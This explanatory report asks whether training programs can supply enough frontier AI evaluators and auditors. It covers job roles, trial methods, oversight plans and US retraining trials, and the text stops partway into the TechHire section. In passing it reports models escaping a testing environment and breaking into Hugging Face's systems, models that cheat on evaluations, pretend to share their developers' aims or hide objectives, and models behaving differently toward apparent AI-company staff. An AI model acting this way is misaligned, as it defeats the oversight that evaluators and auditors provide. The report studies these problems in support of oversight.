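# Whether training programs can produce enough expert evaluators of frontier AI

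## The jobs to be filled and how training programs are tested

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluators design, run or judge tests of what these models can do and how they behave. Some work for the companies that develop the models, others for government institutes, nonprofits or specialist firms, and many are hourly contractors. Plans for overseeing AI companies often depend on having more evaluators than there are today. Training programs might supply them. Economists have studied adult retraining for decades, and the best studies assign places by lottery and track both the people who got a place and those who didn't. Hardly any of this research concerns AI evaluation. How well it applies to the supply of evaluators depends on what evaluators do day to day and what a trial of a training program can measure.

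### Four kinds of work

Building and running model evaluations is mostly software engineering, with a great deal of careful reading. *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a 2026 job advertisement from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and risks, describes the work of running them. The evaluator connects a model to a scaffold (software that lets it use tools and work through many steps), runs it on a set of tasks and checks the results closely, because a bug in the set-up can make a capable model look weak. Much of the checking is reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, and METR warns applicants in *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* to expect lots of them. The evaluator also produces graphs and write-ups for regulators and other readers, and keeps several evaluations moving at once. Other people write the tasks.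 METR's *Task Development Engineer* is a contract job for specialists who invent problems that will stay hard as models improve, confirm that each one is solvable and correctly specified, and establish how well humans do on it.

People who build hacking evaluations have to know how to hack. One such job at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is 60 percent evaluation design, 30 percent infrastructure work, and 10 percent reports and research. The designs include cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into, and capture-the-flag puzzles, which are solved by exploiting a planted weakness. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for its cyber and autonomy team adds testing models before release and checking odd behavior, such as cheating in an evaluation.

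AISI asks for practical cybersecurity skills and good Python, and METR wants an engineer who can find faults in an unfamiliar system from its logs. AISI's *Cyber Security researcher* role sits in a team that also includes machine learning researchers and infrastructure engineers, so no single recruit needs every skill. METR tests ability directly, through some mix of code screens, take-home tests, interviews and a work trial of about two days, according to its *Careers* page. Advertisements describe the person an employer hopes for, so actual entrants may know less. Entrants also have to keep learning. For example, METR considers its best-known measure, based on the length of task a model can complete, close to saturation, and expects to be running a successor over the following 6 to 18 months.

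A red-teamer attacks a model or its safeguards to find failures before others do. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were close to it. One of them starts the day by reading about new AI techniques and threats, then meets colleagues to design a test plan. This red-teamer then sets up the test environment, runs attacks, analyzes how the system responds and sends other departments a report with suggested fixes. Another belongs to a team of four at a social media company, where each member monitors a fixed list of keywords and the team's discussions don't go beyond those lists. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience of red-teaming, and their average age was 26. Ren and colleagues found them through online platforms and referrals, so they may not represent the occupation, but they do show that people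 new to red-teaming can enter it.

They would probably not get into the UK AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, which looks for hands-on research experience with large language models and a record of publications at leading machine learning conferences. The team's projects include software that generates attacks automatically. A program that places a graduate in the keyword job has achieved something, but it has not produced someone who could test a frontier model's safeguards. Evaluators with strong technical skills can also lack other knowledge they need. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most red-teamers on company staffs have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics, which matters when they are looking for harmful answers rather than software faults.

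An auditor is an independent person or firm that uses non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the job. After settling the scope, the auditor reads incident reports, internal risk assessments and records of decisions, interviews staff, and repeats some of the company's own tests to check the results. The auditor might find, for example, that the company followed its own rule for approving a release. The company may correct factual errors in the draft before the auditor issues the report. A light audit takes a small team a few weeks. A deeper one takes months and has a lead auditor, who is responsible for the whole audit and brings in specialists in fields such as security and biosafety.

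Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for particular risks such as biological weapons. Few individuals have all of that expertise, so auditors need to work in teams. Auditing is also a separate skill, which involves deciding what evidence is sufficient, sampling records sensibly, and documenting the work so that another auditor could repeat it. Auditors must also be independent, which no course can teach. Many of the qualified people hold shares in frontier AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They see promise in academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills and would need only supplementary training.

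Much of this describes a profession that hardly exists yet. AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, launched in January 2026 and is still at the pilot audit stage. For now, it values verifiable impact more than formal credentials.

Expert graders judge whether a model's answer would be good enough in their own profession. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation read a request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and explained their rankings in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) used a quicker method, in which three evaluators judged each item within a limit of 20 or 30 minutes and the majority decided. Graders must already know the profession. Aptura, for example, asks for five to eight or more years in audit or financial controls from applicants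 who would write grading criteria for AI-made audit papers and review the results.

Graders' work is irregular. Fortune (2026) reports that contractors at Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, work from 10 to 40 or more hours a week on projects that last weeks or months. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer who composed sample questions, an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria. Every task took hours, and a reviewer then checked it. Her project ended within days of her starting. Mercor sells such work as material for training models, so a body that wants the same professionals for oversight has to compete for them with AI companies, whose rates for lawyers are reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

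Except in junior red-teaming roles, people entering these jobs tend to have years of experience. A program of a few months is unlikely to produce an engineer, a biologist or an accountant, but it can add to existing skills, for example by teaching model testing to someone who already knows how to break into networks. The people best placed to learn these additional skills are often close to getting the job without help, so it is hard to tell what the program contributed.

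### What a placement count leaves out

A training provider can easily count its graduates and the jobs they found, but these counts don't measure the program's effect, because some graduates would have found those jobs anyway.

In a randomized trial of a training program, chance decides which eligible applicants get a place. For example, 200 applicants might pass the entry test for a hypothetical evaluator course with 100 places, and the provider would draw lots. The 100 who lose the draw form the control group, and their later careers show what would have happened to the other group without the program. Because the draw is random, the two groups should start out roughly alike in talent, motivation and contacts, so the program is the likely cause of any large difference between them later.

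| One year after the lottery | Offered a place | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Took the course | 80 | 0 |
| Took this course or similar training | 80 | 40 |
| Work as evaluators | 50 | 30 |

Of the 80 people who took the course, 45 now work as evaluators, so the provider can advertise a placement rate of 56 percent. Five of the 20 who turned their place down have such jobs too. The effect of the offer is the average difference between everyone with an offer and everyone without one, whether or not they took part:

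50/100 − 30/100 = 20 percentage points

The course has therefore produced 20 added specialists, meaning people who are in the target job because of it. This evidence suggests that the other 30 evaluators in the group offered the course would have got the job without it.

The comparison includes the 20 people who declined because the control group also contains people who would have declined, and nobody can identify them. Removing decliners from only one group would compare keen applicants with a mix of keen and less keen ones. Researchers call the difference between the full groups the "intention-to-treat" effect. If the offer made no difference to those who declined it, dividing this 20-point effect by the take-up rate of 0.8 gives an average effect of 25 points per participant.

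Placement rates especially overstate the effect of selective programs. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, examined four randomized evaluations of sector-focused training, which prepares people for particular occupations in demand. These programs combine teaching with screening of applicants, employer ties and help with placement. The paper notes that people who pass the screening are probably more motivated, and better at math and reading, than the usual clients of employment programs. Such people would do comparatively well without any training. All four evaluations held their lotteries after the screening, so both the people offered training and the comparison group had passed it. The findings therefore apply only to people who can pass the screening.

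People in the control group may also get trained. In the example, 40 of the 100 found similar training elsewhere, while 80 in the offered group received training. This gap of 40 percentage points is the service contrast, or how much more training the offered group received than the control group. If the control group had received just as much training of the same quality, the trial would show an effect near zero even if the training worked. A small effect can mean weak teaching or a small service contrast, and readers need to know the service contrast to tell which.

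The size of the groups also matters. With 100 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about 7 to 33 points. With 20 in each group and the same proportions, so that 10 people with an offer and 6 without one have the job, the interval runs from about −10 to 50 points, which fits a useless program and an excellent one equally well.

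Even a large, well-run trial can overstate how many evaluators a program adds to the field. If employers have money for a fixed number of posts, the 20 extra evaluators may hold jobs that other candidates would have filled. This is called displacement. A trial cannot detect it when the displaced candidates are outside the study. When they are in the control group, the estimated effect grows, because each such job adds one to the trained group's count and takes one from the control group's. Displacement should be small where posts are empty for lack of qualified people.

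Many programs will not assign places by lottery, but researchers can then look for a quasi-experiment, in which a rule, cutoff or accident determines who gets a place. If the invented course had admitted everyone who scored 70 or more on its entry test, a researcher could compare applicants who scored 70 or 71 with those who scored 68 or 69, because the two groups are much alike. The comparison depends on nothing else changing at the cutoff, and it provides little evidence about applicants far above it, who may matter most in a selective field.

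### How far the retraining evidence reaches

The logic of these comparisons applies as much to a fellowship for machine learning researchers as to a course for computer technicians, but the findings of past trials generalize less well.

Most of the trials studied low-wage or unemployed adults. In the evaluations that Katz and colleagues examined, almost all participants had finished high school but most had no degree, and some providers required only sixth- to tenth-grade reading and math. METR selects candidates with a code screen and AISI by publication record, so both draw from a different population. A program for evaluators could therefore do better or worse than the programs in the trials. An experienced security engineer may learn in weeks what a beginner could not learn in a year. But the same engineer may also enter AI evaluation without the program, in which case the control group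 does well and the program adds few people, however good its teaching.

The job markets differ too. Sector-focused programs pick occupations with strong local demand and usually lead to a certificate that employers in the field, such as hospitals, recognize. METR and AVERI judge applicants largely by demonstrated work, so a certificate may not help someone get hired there.

The trials mainly measured earnings and employment, which are the right outcomes for a program meant to raise incomes but only a rough proxy for skill at oversight. A salary is some evidence of skill, since an employer chose to pay it, but an evaluator who overlooks a dangerous capability can earn as much as one who finds it, and the mistake may stay hidden for a long time. Only direct tests of judgement could tell the two evaluators apart, and such tests need a standard that experts accept. In *GDPval*, human graders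 from the same occupation agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. On the *Remote Labor Index*, evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time on the simpler verdicts behind its automation rate, but 56.9 percent of the time when they had to choose between two pieces of work or call a tie, where guessing would have produced 33 percent agreement.

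## Oversight plans that count on more evaluators

Plans for outside checks on frontier AI companies multiplied in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment that summer and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some are voluntary promises with deadlines a few weeks away, and others are proposals for legislation. All of them need qualified evaluators, but they differ on who qualifies and on what happens when a company can't find one.

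### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to review progress. The administration announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

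The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some in December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet its hiring deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor does not yet have the staff for the job.

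Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves assessor qualifications and independence undefined, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap still matters if evaluators are scarce. Without a minimum qualification, a shortage won't stop companies from meeting the deadline, because they could hire firms that know how to check records but have never tested a frontier model. The shortage would then lower the quality of the audits, which outsiders would find much harder to notice than a missed deadline.

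Desai separates technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to assess controls and evidence. Audits need both, and neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. Assurance is already an established profession. For example, AICPA, the American accountants' body, has joined with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, to combine a standard examination of a firm's controls with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter. Arrangements like this could bring many experienced auditors into AI work fairly quickly, but they would do less to increase the number of people who can judge whether a frontier model is hiding a dangerous capability.

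### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive made a more demanding proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities and let outsiders verify that they do. As a first step, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.

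The evaluators have come from existing organizations so far. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR had begun work under these terms and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. It wants evaluators who can assess frontier models and understand how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They must also hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

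The METR team has six members, who have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If each of the six companies in the accord took a team of the same size, they would need 36 people. METR's whole staff is about 35, by the count given below. Other organizations can supply evaluators too, and a company might manage with fewer, but embedding occupies evaluators for longer than a test before release does, because someone who follows one company's training runs and decisions all year is not available to another.

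Anthropic has also promised money for new capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which together comes to at least $400 million a year. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Spent entirely on salaries at the top of METR's advertised range, $400 million a year would pay for almost 800 evaluators. Much of the money will presumably go on computing, software and management, but even a fraction would cover far more evaluators than METR employs. The announcement is less specific about who the evaluators would be. Accenture may train its own staff, hire from the field or do both, and hiring from METR or a government institute would only move existing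 evaluators between employers.

Embedding creates another demand for staff, because evaluators who spend years in one company may lose their independence from it. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He expects evaluators with a desk and a badge to make friends among the staff and find it harder to criticize the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, shares his concern. Companies could limit the problem by rotating evaluators, but each rotation requires an equally capable replacement, who must then learn a new company's systems.

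*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five elements for legislation. One is embedded evaluators, and another is testing and auditing. If Congress adopted both, companies would need embedded evaluators and outside auditors, drawn partly from the same pool.

### What happens when nobody qualified can be found

Massachusetts is considering one of the strictest state proposals. It relies on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with no ties to the industry or the government. These organizations would see models before release, question the companies and recommend changes. They would also regularly assess each company's compliance with the law and the risk from its models. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff such a regime, and that training more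 may take longer than many expect. Some of the people giving this warning want these organizations to exist, and so would have had reason to play the problem down.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, already allows for a possible shortage of evaluators. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose large-scale risks. They may go without this evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the company has to account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

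The exception is reasonable from a company's point of view, since it can't hire evaluators when none are available. It also means that a shortage of evaluators reduces oversight without delaying a release. The accord has a similar weakness because it sets no standard that a poorly qualified auditor would fail. In both cases the company can go ahead, and the public bears the consequences of the shortage. A rule against releasing a model until a qualified evaluator had tested it would shift those consequences to the company and give it a strong reason to pay for training.

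### A system for accrediting auditors

Brundage and colleagues consider supply in more detail. They want to increase the number of audit providers quickly without lowering quality, and they treat rapid growth and maintaining quality as separate challenges with their own remedies. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models or want to audit AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, so they know the work well and have an interest in its growth.

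The number of people the plan requires depends on how much confidence an audit is meant to provide. The plan has four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 corresponds to the best of current practice and is the recommended baseline for frontier AI in general. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors at that level see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, for technical and organizational reasons, so more staff alone would not make them possible.

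The breadth of the audits adds to the demand for evaluators. Auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. They would also examine computing hardware and how the company makes decisions.

An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose periodic in-depth reviews, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. Automation would save labor on what software can check, but people would still have to build the monitoring, investigate what it flags and decide whether earlier conclusions still hold.

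To make sure that the growing number of auditors is competent, the paper recommends a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program with tiered certifications, endorsements for particular specialties, and ways of holding auditors accountable. Tiers could, for instance, let a newcomer qualify for limited work under supervision long before qualifying to lead an audit. An endorsement could show competence in biosecurity or information security without implying expertise in other areas. This suits the field better than a single certificate would, because few people have the full range of expertise. It also fits the paper's suggestion that organizations too specialized to conduct a whole audit subcontract parts of it or form consortia.

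A separate body would audit the auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American nonprofit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could punish poor work, for example by withdrawing accreditation.

Accreditation could increase the supply of evaluators indirectly. People who want to enter the field now have to work out what METR or AISI will look for in a work trial. With a public standard, they would know what to learn, and training providers would know what to teach. A certificate would also be worth having if AI companies could choose only accredited auditors. But accreditation doesn't produce skill, and the paper's most direct idea for doing that is the supplementary training for academics already mentioned.

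Accreditation might at first reduce the number of auditors, because some people now doing the work would fail to qualify. The independence rules would have the same effect. People would have to disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. This would delay some of the most capable recruits, who would come from AI companies, and might put off people who want to keep the option of a better-paid job at an AI company. There are good reasons for these rules, since an auditor who hopes to be hired by the company under audit is not fully independent, but plans for a larger pool have to allow for the people the rules exclude.

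The paper also asks governments and AI companies to legally protect researchers who test models in good faith and follow accepted practice. This could bring more people into the field, because outsiders could gain experience on real systems without first getting a job at an evaluation organization. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on the number and quality of audits and auditors. Such reports would help anyone planning a training program, because public evidence on the current supply of evaluators is patchy.

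### How short the supply is

METR is the clearest example. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) ("Even $500,000 a year can't fill the posts"), a Chinese news report from August 3, relays a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. METR had 35 people at the time. Barnes wanted a team many times that size and had been able to raise the money for it, but couldn't find the people. Companies, governments and religious groups had asked METR for help understanding or testing AI, which was far more work than its staff could do.

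METR's pay supports Barnes's account of a shortage. Its advertisement for someone to run evaluations offers between $286,000 and $503,000 a year, so a lack of money does not explain its vacancies. The vacancies don't necessarily mean that few people apply, only that too few both meet METR's standard and accept its offer. Barnes also had a reason to stress the shortage in public, since the interview was a good way to reach potential applicants.

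The plans above depend on where graduates work as well as how many there are. METR describes its base pay as competitive with the top AI companies, which suggests that it competes with them for the same people. A program that trained another 50 excellent evaluators would not necessarily give METR 50 more candidates, because an AI company could hire most of them. They might do useful safety work there, but they would not be independent evaluators.

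METR's hiring difficulties show that money alone has not been enough at the senior end of the field, where several of the plans would recruit their first teams. But METR is only one employer, and an unusually selective one, so a consulting firm or a government institute might not have equal trouble filling every post. Junior red-teaming jobs are evidently open to newcomers. METR's headcount of 35 also includes the people who run the organization, so it doesn't measure the number of working evaluators.

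### Whether people are the main constraint

Chiodo has the most demanding view of how many kinds of expert an audit needs. He told Krywko that an audit team has to include every role on the development team, because auditors can't assess a job that none of them knows how to do. If a company has specialists who design training tasks, for example, the auditors need someone who knows that work. He also thinks that auditors need to talk to the company's staff more than they need its documents, because even a million files are useless if nobody explains where to look.

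Read strictly, Chiodo's rule would be very hard to meet. AI companies employ many kinds of specialists, some in fields that hardly exist elsewhere. The obvious people to audit such a specialist are former colleagues, but a cooling-off rule would delay them. Chiodo's rule doesn't require as many auditors as developers, since one person could cover a role that 50 employees share, but it may still be too strict. Financial auditors assess banks without having traded derivatives themselves, and they bring in a specialist for anything they can't judge. Chiodo bases the rule on his experience of audits, and it is probably best read as a warning about gaps in a team's knowledge. If nobody on the team understands how a company generates its training data, the team is unlikely to notice a problem there.

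Other people in the field think evaluators have more pressing problems than a shortage of people. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Many share a single connection with other testers and reach its limit on requests before they can complete a thorough evaluation. Larger tests also use more and more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client asked for a harder hacking test built on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

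Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says most of these problems arise because companies aren't required to let outsiders test unreleased models. The outsiders therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies and can't insist on more time or better access. Training more evaluators would not change that, and it might weaken their position further if companies could then replace a troublesome evaluator more easily.

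A lack of authority limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed on in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A larger team would have got through more in six days, but it still could not have queried that model.

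Goyal and colleagues also tried to measure how much difference an auditor's resources make. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied its access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which stood for computing power. The probe received either the model's answers alone or the answers and some of the calculations inside the model. The researchers could then find combinations of the three resources that gave equally good results. Where more of one resource can make up for less of another, an auditor could accept less access in return for, say, more queries.

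The answer depended on the task:

| Task for the simulated auditor | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
| Detect whether a developer swapped in the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal calculations |
| Detect lies in a chatbot's replies | 4 language models | A first look at the internal calculations, with modest gains from queries and computing power |

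When the probe was tested on kinds of lies that were not in its training data, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power did. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send the model queries did not.

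These results are good evidence that access can decide whether an audit succeeds. They can't show that access matters more than staff, because the experiment had no human auditors whose number or skill could vary. The method also assumes considerable expertise, because for each combination of resources it keeps the best score from a range of probe designs, which is what a skilled auditor might achieve. A less skilled auditor with the same access and computing power could choose a worse design. The models were much smaller than frontier systems, and the researchers already knew the right answers in all three tasks.

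Access is probably the main constraint at some companies, and the supply of evaluators at others. If a company offers only a few days on a shared connection, extra evaluators would mostly wait for access. If it opens its offices and training records, the limit soon becomes the number of people who can make sense of them, and this is where Barnes's complaint bears on the plans for embedded teams. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made a similar point after METR's team moved into Anthropic, stressing expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. The demand for evaluators therefore depends on the oversight plans themselves. If companies keep access narrow, a training program could produce capable graduates with little to do.

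More staff and better access would not solve every problem. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be. The differences were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to users who seemed to be employees of AI companies, a group that embedded evaluators may closely resemble. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this. A course can teach established evaluation methods to people with suitable backgrounds, but researchers would have to invent the missing ones, and trials of adult retraining offer little evidence on how to train such researchers.

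## Three US public programs that did not raise earnings through training

A program for AI evaluators would have to move people into jobs they would not otherwise have reached. The US Department of Labor has tried to do this in other occupations for decades and has paid for large randomized trials of its programs. In three of these trials, researchers detected no lasting gain in earnings from the training. Two of the three programs trained people for skilled jobs that American employers were filling from abroad. Those two programs relied on much the same assumption as the plans for more evaluators, that employers short of skilled staff will hire the people a program trains.

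### Training funds under the Workforce Investment Act

The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 created a national system of job centers, which offered help at three levels. Core services were open to everyone and mostly meant using a resource room to search for jobs. Intensive services added help from staff, such as skills assessments and one-on-one advice. Some people could then get a voucher-like account to pay for a course from an approved training provider.

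Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports a trial that measured what each level of service added. The researchers selected 28 local areas at random so that the results would represent the ordinary national program instead of a few well-run sites. From late 2011 to early 2013, they enrolled more than 35,000 job seekers and randomly assigned them to core services alone, core services and staff help, or both plus training funds. The limits on each group's services lasted 15 months.

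Staff help raised earnings. In a federal database of employer-reported earnings, people with access to staff help earned about $3,300 more over three years than people with core services alone, or 7 percent. In surveys covering 30 months, the gain was about $7,100, or 20 percent. The extra help was modest. People with access to it received an average of 27 more minutes of one-on-one assistance, along with more workshops and assessments. Part of the benefit may have come from better course choices, since people with staff help were more likely to earn a credential even though the program paid for neither group's training.

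Access to training funds produced no detectable further gain in earnings over 30 months. The group with access tended to earn a little less than the group with staff help alone at first, when more of its members were in class, and about the same later. A typical trainee enrolled about three months after the lottery and finished five months later, which left almost two years for a gain to appear. Only 41 percent of the people with access to funds who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it.

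The funds had little effect on how many people trained, however. Half of the group with access to them enrolled in some kind of training within 30 months, but so did 41 percent of the group with staff help alone, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. The gaps in completion (39 against 30 percent) and credentials (29 against 24 percent) were just as narrow. With a service contrast of 9 percentage points, even very good training would barely change the average for the whole group. Suppose that a course raised a trainee's earnings by $4,000 a year, and that the funds made no difference to people who would have trained anyway. The effect of the offer would then be:

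0.09 × $4,000 = $360 a year

That is about a third of the yearly gain from staff help according to the employers' reports, and chance differences between the groups could easily hide it. Mathematica therefore calls the evidence on training inconclusive, although it leans toward no benefit within the period studied.

Within 15 months of the trial's start, the program had paid for training for 31 percent of the group with access to funds, but that access raised enrollment by only 9 percentage points. By a rough count, more than two-thirds of the people it paid for would have trained without its money. Anyone who funds training for future AI evaluators also risks paying for people who would have trained anyway, and the risk is probably greater where applicants can afford the course or have an employer who would pay for it.

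Mathematica also suggests reasons why the training itself may have been weak. The courses did not always match what local employers needed, and only half of the trainees said they had found a job because of their training. About one in five trainees with access to the funds left a course before finishing it. Budgets were at their lowest in more than a decade, and many areas ran out of training money at some point. These problems arose in a group where 77 percent had no more than a high school education and about a quarter had not worked in the previous five years.

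### Ready to Work and the jobs filled through H-1B visas

Ready to Work served people with more education. In 2014 the Labor Department awarded $180 million to 24 local partnerships of employers, training providers and public agencies. The grants funded efforts to prepare long-term unemployed people for work, particularly in occupations that employers were filling with skilled foreign workers on temporary H-1B visas, according to the department's *The Ready to Work Partnership Grant Evaluation* (2022).

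In *The Ready to Work Partnership Grant Evaluation*, Klerman, Herr and Martinson (2022) report the final results of a trial at four of the 24 partnerships. They chose these four partly because the programs looked strong, so the average partnership probably did worse. About 3,600 people took part. Their average age was 45, and between 44 and 79 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, depending on the site. Their education makes them more like potential AI evaluators than most people in retraining trials are, but more than 80 percent were out of work when they joined.

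All four programs prepared people for jobs in information technology (IT), and three of them also covered other industries. The San Francisco program, run by the nonprofit Jewish Vocational Service (JVS), taught business administration, digital marketing and the administration of Salesforce, a customer database system. The other three put together a mix of courses, work placements and job search help for each person, and the one in Rochester, New York, put most weight on finding a job quickly. People with a place in the Portland program attended 18 weeks of occupational training on average, and those in the other three about nine weeks. These averages include people who attended none. The control groups also trained, so the programs added much less than this:

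| Program | Extra weeks of occupational training | Quarterly earnings, offered a place | Quarterly earnings, control group | Plausible range for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland Tech Connection | 3 | $8,210 | $9,275 | −$2,000 to −$200 |
| JVS, San Francisco | 6 | $10,183 | $9,680 | −$600 to $1,600 |
| Finger Lakes Hired, Rochester | None detected | About $6,800 | About $6,800 | −$900 to $800 |
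| Reboot Northwest, Portland | None detected | About $8,400 | About $8,400 | −$600 to $1,200 |

The earnings are averages for 1 to 2.5 years after the lottery, and the ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals. In Maryland, people with a place earned less than the control group partly because they spent time in the program. Their loss faded after a little over two years, but they did not go on to earn more than the control group. The researchers tracked everyone for more than three years, and early applicants for more than four and a half, and found no sustained rise in earnings at any site.

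In every program except Rochester's, the share of people who earned a credential was 10 to 22 percentage points higher than in the control group. Most of these credentials were certificates for completing a short course. The increase in professional certifications and licenses, which are harder to earn, was at most 7 points. Employers had only a small part in the training. People with a place spent an average of one to four weeks in internships or on-the-job training, and only the Maryland program clearly raised this above the control group's level.

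With around 1,000 people at a typical site, the trial could reliably detect only gains of at least $1,400 a quarter, which is more than most training programs achieve. Combining the four sites reduced this to about $700 a quarter, or roughly 8 percent of what the control groups earned, so the trial could still have missed a real gain of $500 a quarter.

Klerman and colleagues think the most likely reasons for the result are the small samples and the small amount of extra training. They offer two other possible explanations. The services may have been the wrong mix for older, educated workers, who can face age discrimination and have outdated skills. The programs may also have had less to add because employers were hiring freely. The department designed the grants for the aftermath of a deep recession, but the programs ran during a long recovery, and about 80 percent of the control group worked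 at some point in the main follow-up period.

The San Francisco results are more encouraging for filling technical jobs. Abt Global, which evaluated the program, surveyed participants 18 months after the lottery and found that 31 percent of those offered a place were working in the IT industry, against 20 percent of the control group. By that measure, the program added 11 IT workers for every 100 people offered a place, though some of them may have had non-technical jobs.

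The survey results also differed from the earnings records. In the survey, people with a place earned the equivalent of $37,271 a year from their current jobs, compared with $28,438 for the control group, counting those without a job as earning nothing. The federal database showed no such gain. Contract work might explain the difference, because it is common in IT and the database leaves it out. But people with a place were not clearly more likely to report contracting or self-employment, so this explanation works only if some of them described contract jobs as regular ones. Their total income in the previous month was not clearly higher either, and about a fifth of the participants did not answer the survey. This problem would be worse in a trial of training for AI evaluators, because many graders and red-teamers are contractors and payroll records could miss much of their work.

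### TechHire and its sister program

In 2016 the Labor Department tried again to reduce employers' reliance on H-1B workers. It awarded $150 million to 39 TechHire programs and $54 million to 14 programs under the Strengthening Working Families Initiative, according to the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of Strategies Used in the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative*. TechHire was mainly for young adults who had left school, and the other initiative was for low-income parents who needed child care to attend training. Both offered courses in IT, healthcare and advanced manufacturing.

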